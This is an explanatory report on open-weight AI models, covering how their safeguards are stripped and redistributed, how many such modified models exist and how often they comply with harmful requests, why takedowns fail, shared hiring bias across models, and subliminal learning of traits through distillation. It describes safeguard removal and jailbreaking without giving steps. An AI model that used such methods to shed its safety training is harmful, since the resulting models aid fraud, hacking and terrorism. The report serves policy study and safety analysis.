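# The spread of biased and unsafe AI models and the weakening of cooperation on safety standards

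## What are open-weight models, and what is an AI safety standard?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and people can use it only through the developer's app or programming interface. The strongest models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

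An AI safety standard is a shared rule for testing, building or releasing models. Many of these rules depend on the developer being able to see how people use a model and change it when something goes wrong. This is usually possible with a closed model, but once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer generally can't monitor or change their copies.

Journalists often call open-weight models "open source". Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the term is imprecise, because developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves. Outsiders can run and probe a model but can't check what data it was trained on.

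### From download to product

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. It uses numbers called weights to compute, from the text so far, a probability for every token that could come next. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. Training starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually came next. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights to favour useful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. A model's skill at programming and its tendency to refuse to help with a weapon are therefore mixed together in the weights, and an engineer can't check for either by reading a separate line of code.

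A company can build its own product from such a file. Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Companies usually do this by fine-tuning, which means they continue training the published weights on a smaller set of their own examples, at a fraction of the original cost. The model may well keep behaviour that the new examples don't affect. Customers get a proprietary product with a new name, and they may not be able to tell from using it which model it was built on.

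Distillation copies a model's behaviour without access to its weights. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model on them. This requires only access to the model's interface, so the behaviour of closed models can be copied too. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

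Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse such requests, runs separate programs that screen questions and answers, and watches accounts for misuse. When a developer releases a model's weights, only the training comes with them, because the filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers. Anyone who has the weights can then train the model to stop refusing. The House committees put the cost of doing this to the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing.

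A company that uses an open-weight model can add its own protections. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, verifies the model files cryptographically and relies on overlapping guardrails. These measures are DoorDash's choice, and the next company to download the model may take none of them.

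### What publication changes

Suppose Moonshot discovered a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5, such as a tendency to write insecure code in rare circumstances. If the model were closed, Moonshot could check its records to see whom the flaw had affected, correct the model for every user at once, or withdraw it. Because the weights are public, Moonshot could only post a corrected version and ask people to switch. It doesn't know who has the old weights and can't change their copies. Anysphere's Composer 2, like any other product built on Kimi K2.5, would keep the flaw until its developer noticed and retrained it.

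Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, describes this as the absence of a "kill switch". A licence can still impose conditions, and some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such conditions give the developer a legal claim against a user it can identify, which is much weaker than being able to turn the model off.

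The House committees compare the situation with Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. A radio on a tower is easy to locate, but a model, the committees write, can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", and replacing it can take months of work. Cursor has told them that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. That decision rests with Cursor because the power to correct or withdraw an open-weight model has moved from the company that made it to each company that uses it.

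### Three meanings of bias

People who complain of a "biased" model can mean quite different faults.

One problem is that a model can treat groups unequally. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting system after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon had trained the system on ten years of past applications, most of them from men.

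A model that treats every applicant alike can still have a political slant on issues such as abortion or taxation. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion-poll questions with the answers of sixty demographic groups in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They found that models trained on human feedback had shifted towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people.

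Suppression of information concerns what a model leaves out. In April 2025 the U.S. House select committee on China alleged that the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek relies on a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law" (The Japan Times, *DeepSeek poses ‘profound’ security threat, U.S. house panel claims*, 2025). The allegation includes no measure of how often the model withholds or distorts answers. The committee also alleged that the DeepSeek app sends users' data to China. Downloading the weights and running the model on one's own servers avoids the app and its data collection, but any censorship that DeepSeek trained into the weights remains.

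### Three kinds of safety standard

A technical norm sets out an agreed way of doing something. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage the risks of the AI it builds or uses. An auditor can certify that an organisation complies, but certification covers the organisation's procedures and doesn't establish that any particular model is safe.

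The European Union's AI Act makes some safety practices compulsory. Since August 2025, developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. But a developer may never hear about an incident involving a renamed copy of its model on somebody else's server.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Zhipu, made voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks, their own rules for which precautions each dangerous capability requires. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. No outside body can penalise a company that breaks these commitments, but they apply the same text to Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and its American competitors, which no national law has done.

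### How far behind, and whose models lead

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single capabilities index, put the average lag at three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

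On cyber tasks, such as breaking into computer systems, the lag looks somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's researchers found a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher October figure is weak evidence that the gap has widened again.

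The House committees are more alarmed. They write that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If the finding is right, a capability that one company withheld in the spring was free to download by the autumn. That five-month lag is close to the six to seven months, so the disagreement is over whether a lag of that length offers much protection.

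Later estimates of general capability differ. In November Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could grow to nine months, as the United States tightened access to advanced chips and American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. On 3 December, however, Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind. A model can be many points behind after a short lag, because the lag measures how long ago the frontier was at a given score, not how quickly it has advanced since.

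All these numbers may also understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost half. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a host that serves a degraded version makes the model look worse than it is. A reasonable reading of the published estimates is a gap of about three to seven months, depending on the task, with the true figure more likely above that range than below it.

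China's lead among open-weight developers is clearer. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models. Qwen was also the largest model family on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published *Two Loops* in March 2026. American companies also publish weights, including Meta with Muse Glimmer and Nvidia with Nemotron, but Uren judges the American models not as good. On Raschka's chart, Amazon's Ergo is 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

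### How widely people use them

The most-quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, an American marketplace that passes developers' requests to the model of their choice and counts the tokens. According to the House committees' report, as Uren relays it, 60 percent of American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A Bloomberg figure from July measures the share of Chinese models instead. They handled roughly 60 percent of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). GuruFocus, a financial data company, estimated that the Chinese share was less than 10 percent a year earlier.

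These data leave out models that companies run on their own hardware, which generate no OpenRouter bill, and the committees warn that relying on router spending could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are. The data also leave out purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, an omission that could make Chinese models look more common than they are. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported that those two companies still dominate American business purchases, based on the spending records of customers of Ramp, a financial software company. Only 6.1 percent of the businesses in those records that spent money on AI in July paid for a platform serving open-weight and Chinese models.

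Price explains part of the gap between 60 percent and 6 percent. American models can cost up to thirty times as much per token. If open-weight models accounted for 60 percent of tokens at a thirtieth of the price, they would account for less than 5 percent of spending.

Nobody has a good estimate of the overall share. The committees call much of the use "hard to track", and their closest evidence comes from three companies, which is too few to represent an economy. Besides Cursor, they examined DoorDash, which has deployed several families of Chinese models, and Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service. Reuters also found a US government website running an Alibaba model, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that one of the committees'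 twelve recommendations is an AI bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. Such lists would at least make it easier to count the products that use Chinese models.

### Two claims and how they connect

Much of the argument over open-weight models rests on two claims. The first is that wide availability spreads bad behaviour, because a bias or weak safeguard in a published model passes into the products built on it. The second is that rivalry erodes common standards, because a company or government that stops to test expects to fall behind its competitors. Either claim could be true without the other. Copies might spread widely and do little harm, and standards might fail for reasons unrelated to competition.

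If both are true, each could make the other worse. Developers in a hurry would publish models after less testing, and no later agreement could recall them. Capable free models would also weaken the case for restraint among closed developers, because customers could switch to something cheaper and the capability would be available anyway. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall he doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious users elsewhere once capable models are freely available. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, so a smaller lead leaves less room for caution.

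Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that the size of the lead matters much. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. If anxiety about China drives the rivalry, the rivalry could weaken standards even while open-weight models fall further behind. Hedlin argues that open-weight models could instead help the two countries cooperate. If both published frontier open-weight models, he says, their promises would be comparable and a mutual standard would be easier to agree on. He 

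adds that an American proposal that bound only Chinese models would look like an attempt to hobble a competitor.

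## How do models with their safeguards removed spread?

Thousands of modified models are available on public websites, mostly for free. These are copies of open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. The claim that open-weight models spread unsafe behaviour is easiest to check in cases like these, where people spread it on purpose.

Jailbreaking a model means wording a prompt so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. Developers can often block a jailbreak once they learn of it. A model modified to remove its safeguards, by contrast, answers such requests without special wording, and anyone with a copy can pass it on.

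### From original release to finished application

After a developer such as Meta or Alibaba publishes a model's weights, other people download them, alter them so that the model stops refusing requests, and upload the result to a hosting site, usually Hugging Face. Until late 2025, altering the weights this way took a working knowledge of a model's internals, but free software now does it automatically. Financial Times reporters used one such program to remove a Meta model's safeguards in less than ten minutes without special hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The program's developer told them that he had altered a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that all open models face this problem, according to Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*.

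The altered model may still be too big for most home computers. The most common size among modified models is about eight billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model that size takes up 16 gigabytes and needs a good gaming graphics card. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts the file to about 4 gigabytes. The model loses some accuracy but will run on an ordinary laptop. Some people compress hundreds of models that others have altered and publish the copies under their own accounts.

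Many compressed copies also end up in a registry, a catalogue from which a user can fetch and start a model with a single command. A programmer can then build an application on the model, such as a chatbot or a tool for writing malware. Its users don't need to know anything about models. Some applications run as bots on the messaging service Telegram, where people use them simply by sending messages.

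The largest models don't fit this pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, argues that this size is only a logistical barrier, because a company with enough hardware could run a modified copy and sell access to it. Companies have started to sell modified models. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that a start-up in Palo Alto launched one at the end of August 2026, built on GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had released that month.

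### How many there are

The AI security company 10a Labs (2026) published the most detailed count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, that people use to label modified models. They also went through everything that 15 known producers had published. They found 17,727 repositories, the online folders in which people publish models, and then used the language model GPT-5 to sort them into categories and remove false matches.

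That left 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 classed 3,471 as modified originals, whose publishers had removed the safeguards themselves, and 8,164 as compressed copies. The rest were datasets for removing safeguards or blends of several models.

There are on average 2.4 compressed copies for every original, but the number varies widely. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. The people who remove safeguards are mostly different from those who repackage the results. The researchers found at least 1,055 producers, 61 percent of whom had published only one modified model. Compression is much more concentrated, with three redistributors making 52 percent of all the copies. The largest redistributor takes requests from users.

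Production sped up when the automated software appeared in November 2025. Over the next four and a half months, producers published about 338 modified originals a month, up from about 89. Chinese models were the starting point for 1 percent of new modified repositories in early 2024 and have been for roughly half since the spring of 2025. 10a Labs attributes this to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models, which people modify because they are widely available.

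The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a modified model. They classed 411 of these (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning that the developer designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the rise began before the automated software came out. 10a Labs concludes that easy installation matters more than the number of modified models, noting that 43 percent of the applications mention one popular registry in their instructions, while 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the study doesn't compare these applications with ordinary AI applications, which were probably also multiplying over the same period.

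The counts are rough. A keyword search misses any modified model with a name that doesn't suggest the change, and the researchers didn't search Chinese hosting sites or private collections. GPT-5 sorted each repository once, nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, and the researchers didn't estimate how often it was wrong. The totals also count repositories, and several repositories can hold essentially the same model.

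Other counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 report by the American public radio network NPR, counted over 6,000 on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024, but included only models altered by one popular method. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives more than 6,500 for July, based on three tags. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found about 11,000 without relying on names, by starting with a few models known to be modified and tracing the links between models and the datasets used to train them.

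The developer of the automated software claims that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models by May 2026. That exceeds the total 10a Labs found from all methods combined up to March. Production may have accelerated again, he may be counting compressed copies, or the keyword search may have missed many models.

### What modified models will do

A model labelled as having no safeguards may still have them, so Sokhansanj (2025) tested some of these models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The study used keyword searches to collect 8,608 repositories from 1,303 Hugging Face accounts. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may never have had their safeguards deliberately removed. Sokhansanj then picked 20 modified models from different families and five unmodified models for comparison, and gave each one 50 unsafe requests.

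On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 percent of the requests, compared with 19.2 percent for the unmodified models. 10a Labs gives 74.1 percent for the modified models, a figure it takes from an earlier draft. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7 percent of a sample of 300. Smaller modified models were sometimes as compliant as much larger ones, so a model small enough to run on a home computer isn't necessarily safer.

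The 80 percent figure covers more than help with crimes. Sokhansanj wrote some of the requests to test Chinese or European rules, so a model counts as complying with an unsafe request if it writes a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which few people outside China would call harmful. For plainly harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people, compliance rose from about zero to more than 75 percent. It rose least for requests for biased content, such as loan criteria that put North African immigrants at a disadvantage. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove safeguards don't make such content a priority.

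*Guardrails Under Test* similarly reports that two modified models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests for help with terrorism. It also warns that removing safeguards can make a model worse at other tasks. Sokhansanj considers this a minor problem because only about 3 percent of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense. But a fluent answer can still be wrong, and a compliance rate doesn't measure whether the instructions would work.

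### Why takedowns fail

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for either purpose. In early October 2026, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. A month later, the same maker still had another modified GLM-5.3 on the site, along with an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left others up.

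Even with stricter moderation, or a law that required it, a modified model would be harder to remove completely the more copies of it there were. Suppose that moderators have an 80 percent chance of removing each copy, independently of the others. If there are 3 copies, the chance that they remove all of them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. If there are 10 copies, the chance falls to 11 percent. To have an even chance of removing all 10, the moderators would need about a 93 percent chance of removing each one.

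These numbers of copies are realistic. In the 10a Labs data, an original and its compressed copies take up 3.4 repositories on average, or just over 10 for the most-copied producer.

The assumption of independence is less realistic. If Hugging Face closed the account of a large redistributor, hundreds of copies would disappear together, which would make complete removal from that site more likely than in the example. But a registry run by another company would keep its copies, and moderators can't delete copies on private hard drives. If even one copy has almost no chance of being removed, there is almost no chance of removing them all.

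One of the three big redistributors has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, along with the 936 compressed copies it had published. 10a Labs writes that copies of these models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many it checked, so we can't tell how much the removal achieved.

Even if hosting sites removed every modified model, new copies might appear. The original weights would still be online with their safeguards intact, and someone could strip those safeguards again in minutes unless developers find ones that survive release. The developer of the automated software told NPR he is working to keep it available in case hosting sites take modified models down.

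Takedowns can still make modified models harder to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering the finished models to everyone. A few accounts make most of the compressed copies, so acting against them would affect far more copies than acting against the same number of producers. It would also affect legitimate users, who download from the same places.

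### What the counts leave out

The number of modified models online is a poor guide to how much people use them. A modified model can run on a home computer without an internet connection, so neither its original developer nor the hosting site sees what anyone asks it. Downloads are the closest substitute for usage data. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million across the whole collection, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen model. Download counts can overstate the number of users, because a rented server may fetch the same model again every time it starts, or understate it, because one person can pass a downloaded file to many others.

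It isn't clear whether people prefer compressed or uncompressed models. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed models make up 47.5 percent of repositories but only 10.1 percent of downloads. The 10.1 percent is probably too low, because Sokhansanj's method treats a model as uncompressed if its description doesn't state a compression level. The same study credits 21.5 percent of downloads to one account, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest publisher of compressed copies. The download figure is therefore weak evidence that the compressed copies 10a Labs worries about mostly go unused.

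The applications seem to have a small audience. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total (bookmarks that users give to projects they like), an average of about seven each. However, a few popular applications could account for most of the use, and people can run a program without starring it.

We know less about what people want from modified models. The 25 percent figure describes what applications appear to be for, not what their users want, and 10a Labs reports no category for harmless applications, so chatbots and document-processing tools that might be innocent are counted as "ambiguous". One of the few direct studies of users' requests is by the non-profit AI Forensics, which put a decoy image editor on Hugging Face and found that 73 percent of 1,081 submissions were sexual, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult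 deepfakes*. But people who visit an online image editor may have very different aims from people who download a language model.

Some people have legitimate reasons for wanting a model without safeguards. Security researchers need to reproduce attacks to test defences, and ordinary models may refuse to help. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that police could use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Other users are tired of models that refuse to answer harmless questions. Someone who modifies a Chinese model may also want it to discuss Tibet or Taiwan freely, which would remove one of the biases that critics complain about.

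Finally, the counts don't show how many different models there are. The 8,164 compressed copies are repackaged versions of existing models. The 3,471 originals also overlap, because several people often modify the same popular release. Comparing the files' digital fingerprints would catch exact duplicates, but not two slightly different modifications of the same Qwen model, because their files would differ even if the models gave much the same answers.

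## How does one model's bias reach many products?

A bias can spread without anyone intending it, whereas removing a model's safeguards takes a deliberate act. Every company that builds on the same open-weight model may inherit its political slant or its unequal treatment of job applicants. Biases can also pass from one model to another through training data. Chinese developers may build their government's positions into models that people use around the world.

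### Ten employers and one model

Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on closely related ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in 2021, comparing it to farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. According to the summary of their result in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each employer and still leave everyone worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would, because every employer repeats the rule's mistakes.

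Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model and give it the same information, they make the same errors, and one good applicant in five is rejected by all ten. Each employer's error rate is 20 percent in both cases, so an auditor who checked the employers one at a time would see no difference.

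Products built on a shared base model usually have some errors in common and some of their own. Suppose a flaw in the base model makes ten employers reject the same 5 percent of good applicants, and each employer's fine-tuning adds independent errors until it rejects 20 percent in total. The chance that all ten reject a good applicant is still about 5 percent. The shared flaw causes only a quarter of each employer's errors but nearly all the cases in which every employer rejects a good applicant.

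*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where supposedly separate systems fail the same people. Its experiments suggested that this happens more often when systems are trained on the same data, and then tested whether a shared base model has a similar effect. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had warned that products adapted from one model might all fail in the same way unless developers removed the fault during each adaptation, though it added that homogenization "is not inevitable".

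Raghavan himself now thinks critics have overstated the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that employers have a limited number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Once the first employer has hired its favourite, the next moves down the same list, so rejection by one doesn't mean rejection by all. The ten-employer example gives a different answer because it assumes employers will take everyone who passes.

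Monoculture may still change who goes without a job. If a shared algorithm ranks every member of a group at the bottom, the whole group could be jobless, while ninety different algorithms would probably let some of them through. But if no algorithm is that extreme, the shared one can't exclude the whole group, while ninety different ones could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from a single algorithm.

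Their argument is a good answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it is weaker for decisions without a fixed number of places, such as loan approvals. They also set aside, as small, the benefit of having a human read an unsuccessful job application.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An employer that chooses a different model from its competitors avoids a monoculture only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do on more than 350 models. They compared pairs of models, drawn from 71 on a public leaderboard of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, using only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The pairs agreed 60 percent of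 the time on average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models could choose those answers even if they have nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

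A Google model and a model from the company Writer stood out by giving the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. The match doesn't prove that one model came from the other, but it suggests that comparing errors could help to identify related models when companies don't disclose what they built on.

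The researchers then had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated markets in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, about one applicant in 300 would get no interview. If they all used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75 percent would get none. When each employer used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20 percent got none, far fewer than with a single model but far more than with independent decisions. Some of those people were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors.

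The results were different when each employer had one job to fill. Under monoculture, applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted, because those at the top of the shared list received several offers and could choose between them. But employers did worse. Among the markets that used language models, employers were least likely to hire the strongest applicants when they all shared a single model. Hedden and Raghavan accept this objection to monoculture, because several different algorithms together use more information than one algorithm of the same quality.

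### What the hiring studies found

Evidence from real applicants comes from an older kind of software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics used a model for each position to score their play. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were rejected from all ten, more than if the decisions had been independent.

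For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 83,000 invented applications were sent to 108 large American companies. Those applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as chance would predict. Most of the companies probably didn't share a screening vendor, so the difference fits the theory, though the two groups of jobs also differed in other ways.

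Few applicants in the pymetrics data were scored by exactly the same model at two employers. But pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application, so much of the pattern may come from the reused results rather than from similarities between the models.

When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every job, so Bommasani and colleagues also simulated applicants who chose among jobs related to the ones they had applied for. These applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

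The pymetrics data also show how totals can hide unequal treatment of groups. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. This passes the usual American test, which a group fails if its rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants.

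In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to find the stage of training at which bias enters language models. They tested ten open-weight models from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Zhipu, each in two versions. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the post-trained version had then been trained to follow instructions. Each model chose which of two applicants to interview, and the researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that applicant less than half the time.

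The base models excluded 5.6 percent of applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3 percent. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about who was better qualified, which is what an employer would want. But post-training also shifted the average gap in callback rates by 3.6 percentage points against older applicants, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. The post-trained models excluded 20.1 percent of older applicants and 14.5 percent of younger ones.

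These ten models don't share weights, so copying can't explain why most of them moved the same way. Bone and colleagues suspect the cause is shared training data and methods, since many developers use the same public datasets. Employers that choose different models could therefore still share a bias against older people. But the applicants were short synthetic profiles rather than full résumés, and no real employer made a decision, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how many people lose jobs this way.

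### Political slant and later training

The concern about shared base models depends on bias surviving further training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined this for political slant in three models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data are public and don't overlap. They used other language models to classify samples of the training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The data for the base models contained between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

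The researchers then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement to the models 2,160 times, with varied wording. They compared the models' positions on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare, with the positions in the training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Pythia it was 0.66, which wasn't statistically significant.

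Only Olmo 3 had public data for the later stages of training. Its political positions pointed in the same direction before and after post-training, which suggests that they began in the base model. But the post-training data leaned left even more strongly, by 6.3 to one at one stage and 4.5 to one at the next, so we can't tell whether the slant would survive later training that pushed against it. Ceron and colleagues also stress that a correlation doesn't prove that changing the data would change the model.

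In earlier experiments, researchers made models less left-leaning through further training, but only slightly. A company that adapts a model for customer service probably wouldn't cause even that small a shift by accident, because its training examples would contain little about politics.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer that distils another model copies the opinions in its answers along with its skills. Deleting answers that express an unwanted opinion may not prevent this, because of an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025.

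In the main experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and then have it produce lists of numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "owl" more often than it did before fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned animals.

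*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction of this kind shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. The easiest way for the student to predict those numbers is to learn a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it produced the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

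Their work and that of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found several conditions under which the transfer fails or weakens:

- **The teacher and student are different models.** Qwen and Olmo represent the same trait in different ways internally, so a shift that helps to predict one model's numbers doesn't help with the other's.
- **The developer retrains all the weights.** Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition mattered too: a preference for eagles passed on strongly with a large one but weakly with a small one.
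- **The opening instructions change.** Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure rose to 50.4 percent when Qwen's standard opening instruction was present, but was only 12.9 percent without it.
- **The model represents the trait weakly.** Blank and colleagues could not directly shift Qwen towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and those preferences didn't pass to students either.
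- **The developer uses a simpler training algorithm.** The transfer depended on algorithms that adjust the size of the update separately for each weight, as the widely used algorithm Adam does.

These limits make subliminal learning an unreliable way to spread a bias, but some companies will meet the conditions, such as one that uses LoRA to fine-tune a Qwen model on text from another copy of the same model. In the distillation that the House committees allege, Chinese developers would be training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Hidden transfer is unlikely in that case because the models are different, but opinions stated openly in the answers could still carry over.

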